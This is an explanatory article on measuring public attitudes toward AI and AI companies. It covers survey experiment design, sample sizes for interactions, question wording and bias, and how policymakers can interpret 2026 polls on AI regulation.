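| Total sample | Standard error of the interaction | Chance of detecting a true 5-point interaction | Smallest interaction it would detect 80% of the time |
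|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 12% | 18 points |
| 2,000 | 4.5 points | 20% | 12.5 points |
| 12,500 | 1.8 points | 80% | 5 points |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would usually miss the interaction. With that sample, an estimate has to exceed about 12 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least about two and a half times the true size.

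The same poll could probably detect the company's effect if everyone read about AI, since finding a 10-point gap between two halves of a sample takes only about 780 people. Detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many, as a statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), explains. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (the average effect of one factor) and can reasonably be expected to be about half the size. Each of these differences quadruples the necessary sample.

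The survey has to test whether the company's effect on AI differs from its effect on software. With a smaller sample of 500 people per group, the company's 10-point effect on AI would be significant and its 5-point effect on software would not, but the difference between the two could still easily be chance. Concluding from those results that people distrust companies only when they build AI would be a mistake. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many interaction studies appear to work.

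*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the necessary sample also depends on the pattern of results. If the company had no effect on fear of ordinary software, the interaction would be 10 points and a total of about 3,100 people would be enough.

Two changes could make the survey cheaper. People could rate the chance of harm from 0 to 10. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) notes about its own survey that an average captures more information than the share who agree. Or each person could judge four systems, for example in a hospital, a bank, a school and a power station, so 3,100 people would give about 12,500 answers.

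Respondents who see the developer change from one description to the next may guess what the survey is about, but this might not affect their answers much. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments with over 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results. Respondents may still judge each system by comparing it with the previous one, so it would be safest to analyze everyone's first answer separately.

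### What a developer's name suggests

The words "large technology company" might suggest skilled engineers, a profit motive and secrecy about test results. "Public research institute" might suggest good intentions and a small budget. Skill should make people expect less harm and secrecy should make them expect more, so the two could cancel out and hide a real effect.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people infer other traits from a label. In July 2015, 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Those told it was a democracy were more likely than those told it was not to assume that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any difference between the groups in support for attacking it might have come from those assumptions.

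Dafoe and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- Asking people to think about the situation in general terms made little difference.
- Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in what people assumed about those subjects, but not about its religion or oil reserves.
- Making the country's government depend on an accident worked best. In one version an assassin killed the president and the army took over. In the other the president survived and so did the democracy.

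All the versions still led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy. So these assumptions don't always change the result, but a pollster can't know in advance whether they will.

The hospital survey could describe a hospital that received two equally good offers and drew lots to choose who supplies the system. People would then have no reason to assume that a hospital with a technology company's system is richer or busier than one with an institute's. But the draw can't change what they assume about the company. It may not fully prevent assumptions about the hospital either. Dafoe and colleagues found that a lottery only partly solved the problem in an experiment about free childcare at work, perhaps because people who read that they had won a place inferred that their employer offered many places.

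Researchers should state the developer's competence in every description, for example by saying that it has supplied hospitals for ten years. They should also say that a doctor can overrule the system, because people may otherwise assume that AI acts alone and that software only gives advice.

Purpose and secrecy need different treatment, because distrust of AI developers largely consists of believing that they put profit first and hide problems. If every description promised that the developer would publish its safety tests, the survey would remove part of the attitude it is meant to measure. It would be better to tell half of each group that the developer will publish the tests and the other half that it will keep them private. If promising publication removes most of the gap between the company and the institute, secrecy was probably the main worry. With the 6,250 people in the full sample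 who read about AI, the survey could reliably detect a change of about 7 points in that gap.

Too many details make a description tiring or implausible, so respondents will still have to assume some things. Researchers can check for these assumptions by asking about something the developer could not have affected, such as how good the hospital's care was before it bought the system. If the four groups answer differently, they were imagining different hospitals.

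### Several questions for each attitude

The experiment measures average effects, so we can't use it to determine which attitude a particular person holds. For that, a survey needs several items on each attitude and a test of discriminant validity, which checks whether the items measure two separate attitudes.

A common test, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares how strongly items correlate across two sets with how strongly they correlate within each set. Suppose three items about developers have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, and so do three items about the dangers of AI. If items from different sets have an average correlation of 0.25, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the sets seem to measure different attitudes. If that correlation is 0.45, the ratio is 0.9, and the sets are probably measuring nearly the same thing. Researchers usually want a ratio below 0.85 or 0.90.

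*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports ratios below 0.70 for a scale that separates perceived risk from three kinds of trust in AI, including trust in its competence and trust in its benevolence and integrity. People can apparently distinguish what AI might do wrong from whether it is competent or well-meaning. But all the items are about AI, so a pollster would need to repeat the test with items about the companies.

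A weaker test is whether a statistical model with two attitudes fits the answers better than a model with one. *Latent profile analysis of AI anxiety among medical imaging students* shows that a survey can pass this test without clearly separating the attitudes. The researchers measured students' anxiety about AI and about finding a job, and the two-attitude model fitted much better. But the attitudes correlated at 0.79, so they shared 63% of their variation. By the usual standard, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, each set of items should share more variation with the attitude it is meant to measure than the two attitudes share with each other. The items on AI anxiety shared only 42% of their variation with that attitude, and the items on jobs shared 47% with theirs.

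We can apply this standard roughly to the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, by estimating from the published reliabilities how much the items in each set had in common.

| Pair of attitudes | Variation the attitudes share | Variation each set of items shares with its own attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the industry and perceived risk | 23% | 51% and 65% | Distinct |
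| Trust in the industry and trust in AI products | 66% | 51% and 69% | Not clearly distinct |

Distrust of developers and fear of AI pass the test easily, but trust in the industry and trust in its products do not. This is another reason to avoid asking people whether they "trust AI".

Bullock and colleagues also checked whether a single factor, such as a general mood about AI, could explain most of the variation in their survey answers. One factor explained 37% of it, below the customary limit of 50%. They call this check suggestive, not definitive. At 37%, a shared mood or a habit of agreeing could still have strengthened some of the correlations.

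The same kind of analysis can identify mixed items, which tend to fit their scale badly. In two British samples, Schepman and Rodway found that the statement "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" shared 64% to 72% of its variation with their measure of negative attitudes to AI. "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" shared only 17%. Opinions of organizations may explain some of the other 83%. But a bad fit doesn't show what else an item is measuring. The statement that AI systems make many errors fitted even worse, although it doesn't mention organizations.

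### When negative wording looks like a separate attitude

The standard protection against acquiescence is to reverse some of the statements. If half of them call AI companies careful and half call them careless, a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale instead of at one end.

Anthis and colleagues found signs that this matters in surveys about AI. In their 2023 survey, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". These figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both. A few of them may have had a consistent view, for example that people will control AI and use it to destroy each other.

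Reversed statements can make one attitude look like two. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the most common questionnaire on trust in AI, which has seven favorable and five unfavorable statements. They showed 1,485 Americans videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with a single scale. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas the questionnaire's original designers had found a correlation of almost −1 and treated them as opposites.

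Scharowski and colleagues think trust and distrust are probably distinct, but acknowledge that the negative wording could have produced this result. According to *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023), this can happen because some people don't notice that a statement is negative, and others understand an opposite differently than the researchers intended. People with neutral views may also mildly agree with both versions. The paper cites research showing that careless answers from 10% of respondents can be enough to distort the results.

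Suppose that trust and distrust are exact opposites, and that 90% of people answer consistently, with their answers spread evenly from 1 to 7. If the other 10% give every statement a 6, the correlation between a trust item and a distrust item is −0.82 instead of −1. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which also has separate items for trust and distrust, reports a similar correlation of −0.79.

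Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the −0.70, because Scharowski and colleagues used attention checks and excluded only 15 of their 1,500 recruits in total. Distrust was more closely related to negative emotions than trust was, and trust was more closely related to positive ones, which is better evidence that trust and distrust are two attitudes. But the list of emotions is also split between favorable and unfavorable words, so wording could explain this result too.

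The same doubt applies to Schepman and Rodway's two scales, because one contains only favorable statements about AI and the other only unfavorable ones. Still, after the researchers reversed the scores on the unfavorable statements, the scales correlated at 0.40 to 0.48, which seems too low for wording to be the whole explanation.

A survey meant to separate distrust of developers from fear of AI should therefore use the same mix of positively and negatively worded statements for both. If people were asked to agree or disagree that companies are honest and that AI is dangerous, acquiescence would make the two attitudes look more distinct than they are. If the first statement said companies are dishonest, acquiescence would make the attitudes look more alike. The simplest solution is to replace agree-disagree statements with a choice between two opposite answers.

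### Other industries, open questions and question order

Pollsters can measure how much distrust is specific to AI by asking the same question about AI companies and about carmakers, drug companies or banks. They need to ask the same people both questions and should publish how many gave each combination of answers, so that readers don't have to work out a minimum from the two totals. Paired questions can separate general distrust of business from distrust of AI developers, but they can't separate distrust of the developers from fear of what they build.

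After the hospital question, the survey could include an open question about what kind of system and developer people pictured, to show whether they had the same thing in mind. If many of those who read about an institute imagined Google behind it, the experiment has underestimated the effect of the company. But as in Second Raven's interviews, people may invent a picture that justifies the answer they have just given. Putting the open question before the hospital question would avoid this but might change people's answers about the hospital. A pollster could put it first for a random half of respondents and second for the rest to see whether the order matters.

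Randomizing the order of the other questions is useful too. Anthis and colleagues randomized the items within each section of their survey, and the order of the sections where they could. This prevents one fixed order from biasing all the answers in the same direction, but each topline is then an average across different orders, none of which is neutral.

The survey can also randomize whether the questions about companies or the questions about AI come first. If people express more fear of AI when the questions about companies come first, then thinking about companies makes AI seem more dangerous. With 12,500 people, a difference of about 2 percentage points would be statistically significant, whereas a poll of 1,000 would need about 6. But this would only show the effect of a brief reminder of companies. People who always have Mark Zuckerberg in mind when they think about AI would answer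 the same way in either order.

### Interviewing the same people before and after bad news

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can show which attitude changes first. The most useful times to do this would be before and after events that reflect badly on either the companies or the technology, but not both. An accounting scandal at a technology company would damage trust in the company without making AI more dangerous, so if people then became more afraid of AI, distrust would be a likely cause. If trust in AI companies fell after an accident with a university's AI system, fear of the technology would be the likely cause.

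Interviewing the same people each time also requires a smaller sample than running two separate polls, because much of the variation between people cancels out. When Annenberg asked people twice about AI's impact on the country, their answers correlated at 0.64. At that correlation, re-interviewing requires only 36% as many people (1 − 0.64) to measure a change with the same precision.

Pollsters can't know when a scandal will happen, but the first interviews have to take place before it does. Someone therefore has to pay for regular rounds of questions that may turn out to be useless. Another problem is that most real incidents are bad news about both the company and its technology.

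Many people also won't hear the news. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments about Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Giving people the information in a survey changed their attitudes, but the real announcements had a noticeable effect only among people exposed to them. A survey around an AI incident should therefore ask whether people heard about it, and compare changes in attitude between those who did and those who didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, and people who follow AI news may have been changing their minds anyway.

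This finding is also a reason for caution about the hospital experiment, which makes every participant notice who built the system, whereas real patients may never find out.

### Balanced briefings

Some people have never thought about who should test AI systems, and their answers may change as soon as they hear an argument. Balanced briefings give everyone the main arguments before they answer. The best-known example on AI regulation is the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. Voters read a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it before giving their opinion. Experts on both sides had reviewed the briefings and arguments.

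| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) in campaign ads | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| Test AI programs that make important decisions about people before use | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Let the government audit such decision-making programs and make companies fix problems | 77% | 74% | 82% |
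| Create a federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained such programs | 72% | 67% | 81% |

Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that regulation would stifle innovation, but still supported the proposals. So support for regulating AI doesn't depend on people hearing only one side. However, everyone got a briefing, so we can't tell from the survey whether the briefings changed any minds. The respondents came from an online panel that was not a random sample of voters.

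The results are weak evidence that dislike of AI companies is not the main reason people want rules. The ban on deepfakes in campaign ads restrains politicians and the treaty restrains armies, yet both were at least as popular as the rules for AI companies. Disclosure by companies was the least popular of the six proposals, although it should appeal to people who think companies are hiding something. But the proposals differ in many other ways that could affect their popularity. For example, almost everyone dislikes deepfakes.

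A briefing could be a much better test if different groups read different arguments. One randomly chosen group would read that advanced AI is hard to control no matter who builds it, and another that AI companies have cut corners on safety. Both would also read the same arguments against regulation, and a third group would read nothing. If only the argument about companies increased support for a rule, the rule's potential supporters would seem to care more about who builds AI than about what it does. But respondents who have read a briefing no longer represent the public, so the result would predict how opinion might change in a debate rather than what most people think today.

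### A model questionnaire

The eight items below would take about five minutes. The experiment comes first so that no earlier question makes respondents think of companies or dangers. Square brackets mark wording that varies at random.

1. "A hospital plans to use [an AI system / ordinary computer software] to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. [A large technology company / A public research institute] with ten years' experience of hospital systems built it. Doctors can overrule it. How likely is it to seriously harm patients?" (0 to 10)
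2. "What kind of system and what kind of developer did you picture?" (Open answer)
3. "Suppose the most careful organization you can think of built the most advanced AI systems. Would those systems do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts?"
4. "Suppose a company developing AI found a safety problem that was expensive to fix. Would it probably fix the problem before releasing the product, or release the product anyway?"
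5. "Suppose a carmaker found a safety problem that was expensive to fix. Would it probably fix the problem before releasing the car, or release the car anyway?"
6. "How much do you trust the federal government to write sensible safety rules for new technology?" (A great deal, a fair amount, not much, not at all)
7. "Should the law require [companies / universities and government laboratories] to pass an independent safety test before they release a powerful AI system?" (Yes, no, not sure)
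8. For those who answer yes: "Which is closest to your main reason? Powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it. The organizations building it can't be trusted to test it themselves. Any large organization should face outside tests. Safety tests are normal for new products." (Or another reason, in the respondent's own words)

Item 3 measures beliefs about AI itself by having people imagine a developer they trust. Item 4 measures distrust of AI developers, and item 5 repeats the question for another industry to measure general distrust of business. Half the sample should get item 3 before items 4 and 5, and the other half after them. The order of items 4 and 5 should also vary, as should the order of the answer options for items 3, 4, 5 and 8. A longer survey would have at least three items for each attitude, so that researchers could test whether the attitudes are distinct.

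Item 6 is there because people who fear AI may still oppose a rule if they don't trust the government to write it. Item 7 applies the hospital experiment's design to a policy. If support is just as high when the rule covers universities and government laboratories, distrust of companies can't be the main reason for that support.

The answers to item 8 match the four people who might support Quinnipiac's independent safety standards for different reasons. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so item 8 is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it would show which reason supporters find most convincing. Only item 1 needs all 12,500 people. The pollster could ask a random 2,000 of them the other seven items, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points between the two versions of item 7.

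## How should a policymaker read a poll about AI?

A legislator who has to vote on an AI bill can't wait for a pollster to interview 12,500 people about hospital software, and has to rely on polls that mix the attitudes. Five questions help to show what a published result means:

1. What did the item ask about? It might be AI itself, the companies that build it, or businesses in general.
2. Is it a mixed item, which people with different beliefs could answer in the same way?
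3. Which answers were missing, such as a middle option or "not sure"?
4. What did respondents hear first, and who paid for the poll? AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, advises journalists to check the order of the questions. It also says that a question giving a reason for one answer should give a reason for the other.
5. Would the proposed law do what the item described?

Three polls published in October 2026 show how this works.

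### "Too fast"

In late September, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI's development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The question doesn't mention companies, so it mainly measures a belief about AI itself. But companies set the pace of development, so people who think AI executives are reckless might also say "too fast".

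Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast" (the majority), "about right" (27%) or "too slow" (8%). When Pew asked a similar question in February, 16% said they were not sure, but 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). So AP-NORC probably didn't get its majority by making undecided people choose.

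A politician can fairly cite the 64% as evidence against a plan to speed up AI. The figure is much weaker evidence for a ban, and a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The figure also doesn't show who should slow it.

AP-NORC also asked how important it was for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About eight in ten said "extremely" or "very" important, and about half said the same about promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). At least about 30% must have rated both highly, although rules that serve one goal may hinder the other. Since people can call every goal important, how the goals rank is more informative than the 80% figure. Human control and protecting workers ranked well above competing with China.

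This item measures a belief about AI too, but "human control" has more than one meaning. A truck driver the AP interviewed brought up *The Terminator*. Other people may have been thinking of software that turns down loan applications. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. The AP-NORC result supports the general goal of letting people overrule AI systems. It doesn't show whether Congress should start with the most powerful models or with the software used by banks and parole boards, which would probably require different bills. It also doesn't show which humans should be in control, and people who distrust AI executives may not want those executives to have it.

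### "More regulation"

In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. The question is a mixed item because all four of the people who might support Quinnipiac's safety standards could answer "more". Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation, so the question doesn't measure fear.

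The result shows that few Americans want AI deregulated. But what people mean by "more" regulation depends on how much they think there is now. Someone who believes AI companies face no rules might be satisfied with a modest law.

Navigator also asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI:

| Possible regulator | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
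| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

This item comes closer to measuring distrust of AI developers, since about four in five people didn't pick AI companies even though they could pick three options. Some may have preferred three other options, though.

The lead for independent experts is a good argument for outside testing of AI systems. It doesn't show that people want experts instead of government, because experts can't fine a company or block a product unless a law gives someone that power. The words "independent" and "expert" also sound favorable, so a named auditing firm paid by AI companies might score much lower than 48%.

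### "Bad for society"

The third poll, by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), included 2,545 adults and ran from October 9 to 13. In it, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). These answers are beliefs about AI itself, though people may blame companies for the harm they have in mind.

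The two answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone avoided taking a side. In Napolitan News Service (2025), by contrast, 14% of voters said AI programs like ChatGPT were neither good nor bad for America, and 6% were not sure. Some of ABC's 57% may therefore only lean toward "bad". It is harder to explain the strongest answers this way, since 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good.

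The 57% who said AI is bad for society give legislators a reason to look for harms they could reduce, but not to take AI away from people, since 50% in the same poll said AI is good for them personally. At least 7% must have given both answers, as a driver might about cars.

The poll's questions about particular risks are more useful for drafting a law. Of the respondents, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that it would leave people unable to make their own decisions, 54% that it would increase economic inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. The inequality question has the most to do with who owns AI, and it divided the parties by 30 points (66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans), compared with 16 points for extinction. This fits the earlier finding that the parties disagree more about business than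 about AI. Governments shouldn't set their priorities by these percentages, though, because a small chance of extinction could matter more than a large chance of hacking.

### Matching the law to the attitude

If legislators know which attitude is behind a result, they can choose a law that deals with people's actual complaint.

| Attitude | Laws that fit it | Whom they should cover |
|---|---|---|
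| Distrust of AI developers | Outside audits, disclosure of test results, liability for harm | Companies that build AI |
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Limits on what systems may do, tests they must pass before use | Anyone who builds or runs them, including governments and universities |
| General distrust of business | Competition policy, such as blocking mergers | Large companies in any industry |

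Limits on dangerous systems would also have to cover open models, which anyone can download and run. An audit can't show what a stranger will do with a model, even if it shows that the original developer was honest and careful. Someone who only distrusts the big AI companies might welcome open models as an alternative.

A law that addresses one concern can worsen another. Breaking up a large AI company would please people who dislike big business, but people who fear the technology would see two companies racing to build it. Strict safety rules might ease that fear but strengthen big business, by costing so much that only the largest companies could afford to follow them.

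One law can still address several concerns. Suppose a law required anyone who builds a very capable AI system to let outside testers examine it and publish their results, and banned its release if it failed. People who fear AI would get a real limit on it, provided that government laboratories had to follow the law too. People who distrust the developers would get independent testers and public results. People who dislike big business would get closer supervision of some large companies, but no reduction in those companies' market power. If lawmakers let companies choose their own testers, or exempted the armed forces, the law would lose part of what made it popular, and a poll on "AI safety testing" might not show that loss.

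Distrust of companies also doesn't imply trust in a regulator. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, a larger share than for any of the other 12 issues, including corruption (41%). Some of these people may just not know where the parties stand. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said neither party could do a good job on it. Given the eight in ten who wanted the government to keep AI under human control, at least 19% wanted the government to act but trusted neither party to do it well.

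People who distrust both sides may prefer laws that leave officials little discretion. Liability laws let injured people sue, and disclosure laws let outsiders check a company's claims, so neither depends much on the judgment of whoever runs an agency. Licensing does depend on that judgment, so people might support a licensing agency in principle but oppose it under a president they dislike. Trust also varies depending on which government is regulating. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

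### Support for a principle and support for a bill

Most poll questions leave out the trade-offs that come with a bill, but some include one. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But as with Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, many people may not see slower development as a drawback. A harder test would mention higher prices, or a useful product that never comes out.

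People can also agree on a goal and disagree about how to reach it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it. A public that supports more regulation can also include many people who fear too much of it. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure.

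If a quarter of the 66% who expressed support in Navigator's poll turned against a bill because they disliked one part of it, such as its cost or the agency in charge, support would fall to 49.5%, just short of a majority.

Most supporters of more AI regulation also care more about other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when Navigator asked people in October to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, only 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. So at least 45% of Americans want more AI regulation but don't put AI in their top five, which is about two-thirds of those who want more. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill may lose few votes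 over it. That could change quickly, since only 7% had included AI ten months earlier.

Few people know what is in a bill. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew avoids terms like "algorithmic bias" because many respondents wouldn't understand them. That is sensible, but AI bills are full of such terms, so pollsters can't ask about most of what a bill says in questions that everyone understands.

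A policymaker who follows only general questions about AI can also miss changes in opinion on policies that affect people's own neighborhoods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose 12 points within months, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

### Polls with a sponsor

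Many polls on AI come from groups that want a particular law. AAPOR (2022) says that using surveys to produce predetermined results violates its code of ethics, but a sponsor can influence a result without going that far. *Covering Polls*, a handbook for journalists, warns that an interest group's views may affect a poll's wording, timing, choice of respondents and question order. The sponsor also decides which results to publicize.

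Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* is a good example of selection. The group, a consumer advocacy organization that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, lists polls from 2021 to 2025 and concludes that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The polls it cites don't show that. In one, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 17% said expert-level AI should never be developed and another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. Those are large numbers, but they apply only to expert-level AI, and most of the opposition is conditional.

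Public Citizen also reports results selectively within polls. From Quinnipiac's April 2025 survey, it lists the 69% who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI but omits the much closer result on AI's effect on daily life. It describes the overall demand as a crackdown on "Big Tech companies generally and AI specifically", which treats attitudes toward tech companies and attitudes toward AI as the same thing.

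The number of polls on the list makes the evidence look more independent than it is. Five entries come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, and at least four more come from other groups that campaign on technology. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's poll was entirely about advanced AI. The Journalist's Resource points out that surveys on a single subject are more likely to suffer from order effects.

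The tech industry also reports poll results selectively. In its press release, for example, TechNet left out its finding that support for a national policy was lower before respondents heard its arguments.

These polls still have some value. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac, which have no bill to promote, also find majorities who worry about too little regulation, so Public Citizen is right on that point. A reader should look for the same result from a pollster with nothing to gain, and give extra weight to results that hurt the sponsor's case, such as TechNet's finding that 70% thought national standards could still leave room for states. The same caution applies to Navigator Research's polls, because it also publishes advice on political messages.

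### Are the majorities a mandate?

Public Citizen treats the polls as conclusive and warns politicians who side with the industry that most voters disagree with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute makes a similar case in its report *The AI Safety Majority*. According to Cawley's (2026) description of the report in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, voters in both parties favor measures such as safety tests before release and a guaranteed "off" switch. In Britain, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told TechRound that there is "a major misalignment" between the regulation people want and what the government offers. Polo added that people who don't trust the government to protect them are less likely to adopt new technology.

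The best argument for this view is that voters don't need technical knowledge to set a goal. Patients can reasonably insist that someone test new drugs, even though few of them could design a drug trial. The majorities for AI rules have also lasted for years, across both parties and many questions.

Others think the answers are too shallow to guide law. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers are not real opinions, because people asked the same policy question again often changed sides as if at random. According to an iMediaEthics article, some pollsters press people for opinions on subjects they have hardly thought about, or feed them information first to make the public look informed. Rob Wiblin, the host of *80,000 Hours*, suggested to Yam that a critic might consider it too soon to know what people think of AI.

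Yam replied that 95% of Americans have heard at least a little about AI, and that Pew keeps its questions general and often lets people say they are not sure. When Pew asked people whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, a third said they were not sure. Yam compares this group to undecided voters.

Converse's objection is weak against polls of general attitudes to AI. Annenberg's respondents gave fairly consistent answers four months apart, and voters in the University of Maryland's 2024 survey supported regulation even after reading the case against it. The objection is much stronger against claims about public opinion on a particular bill, since a third of Annenberg's respondents couldn't even say whether federal or state governments should take the lead.

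The polls give legislators good reason to regulate AI, but much less guidance on how. Opponents of regulation can't gain much by arguing that voters know too little for their support to count, because the same lack of knowledge would undermine any claim that voters would reject a bill once they understood it.
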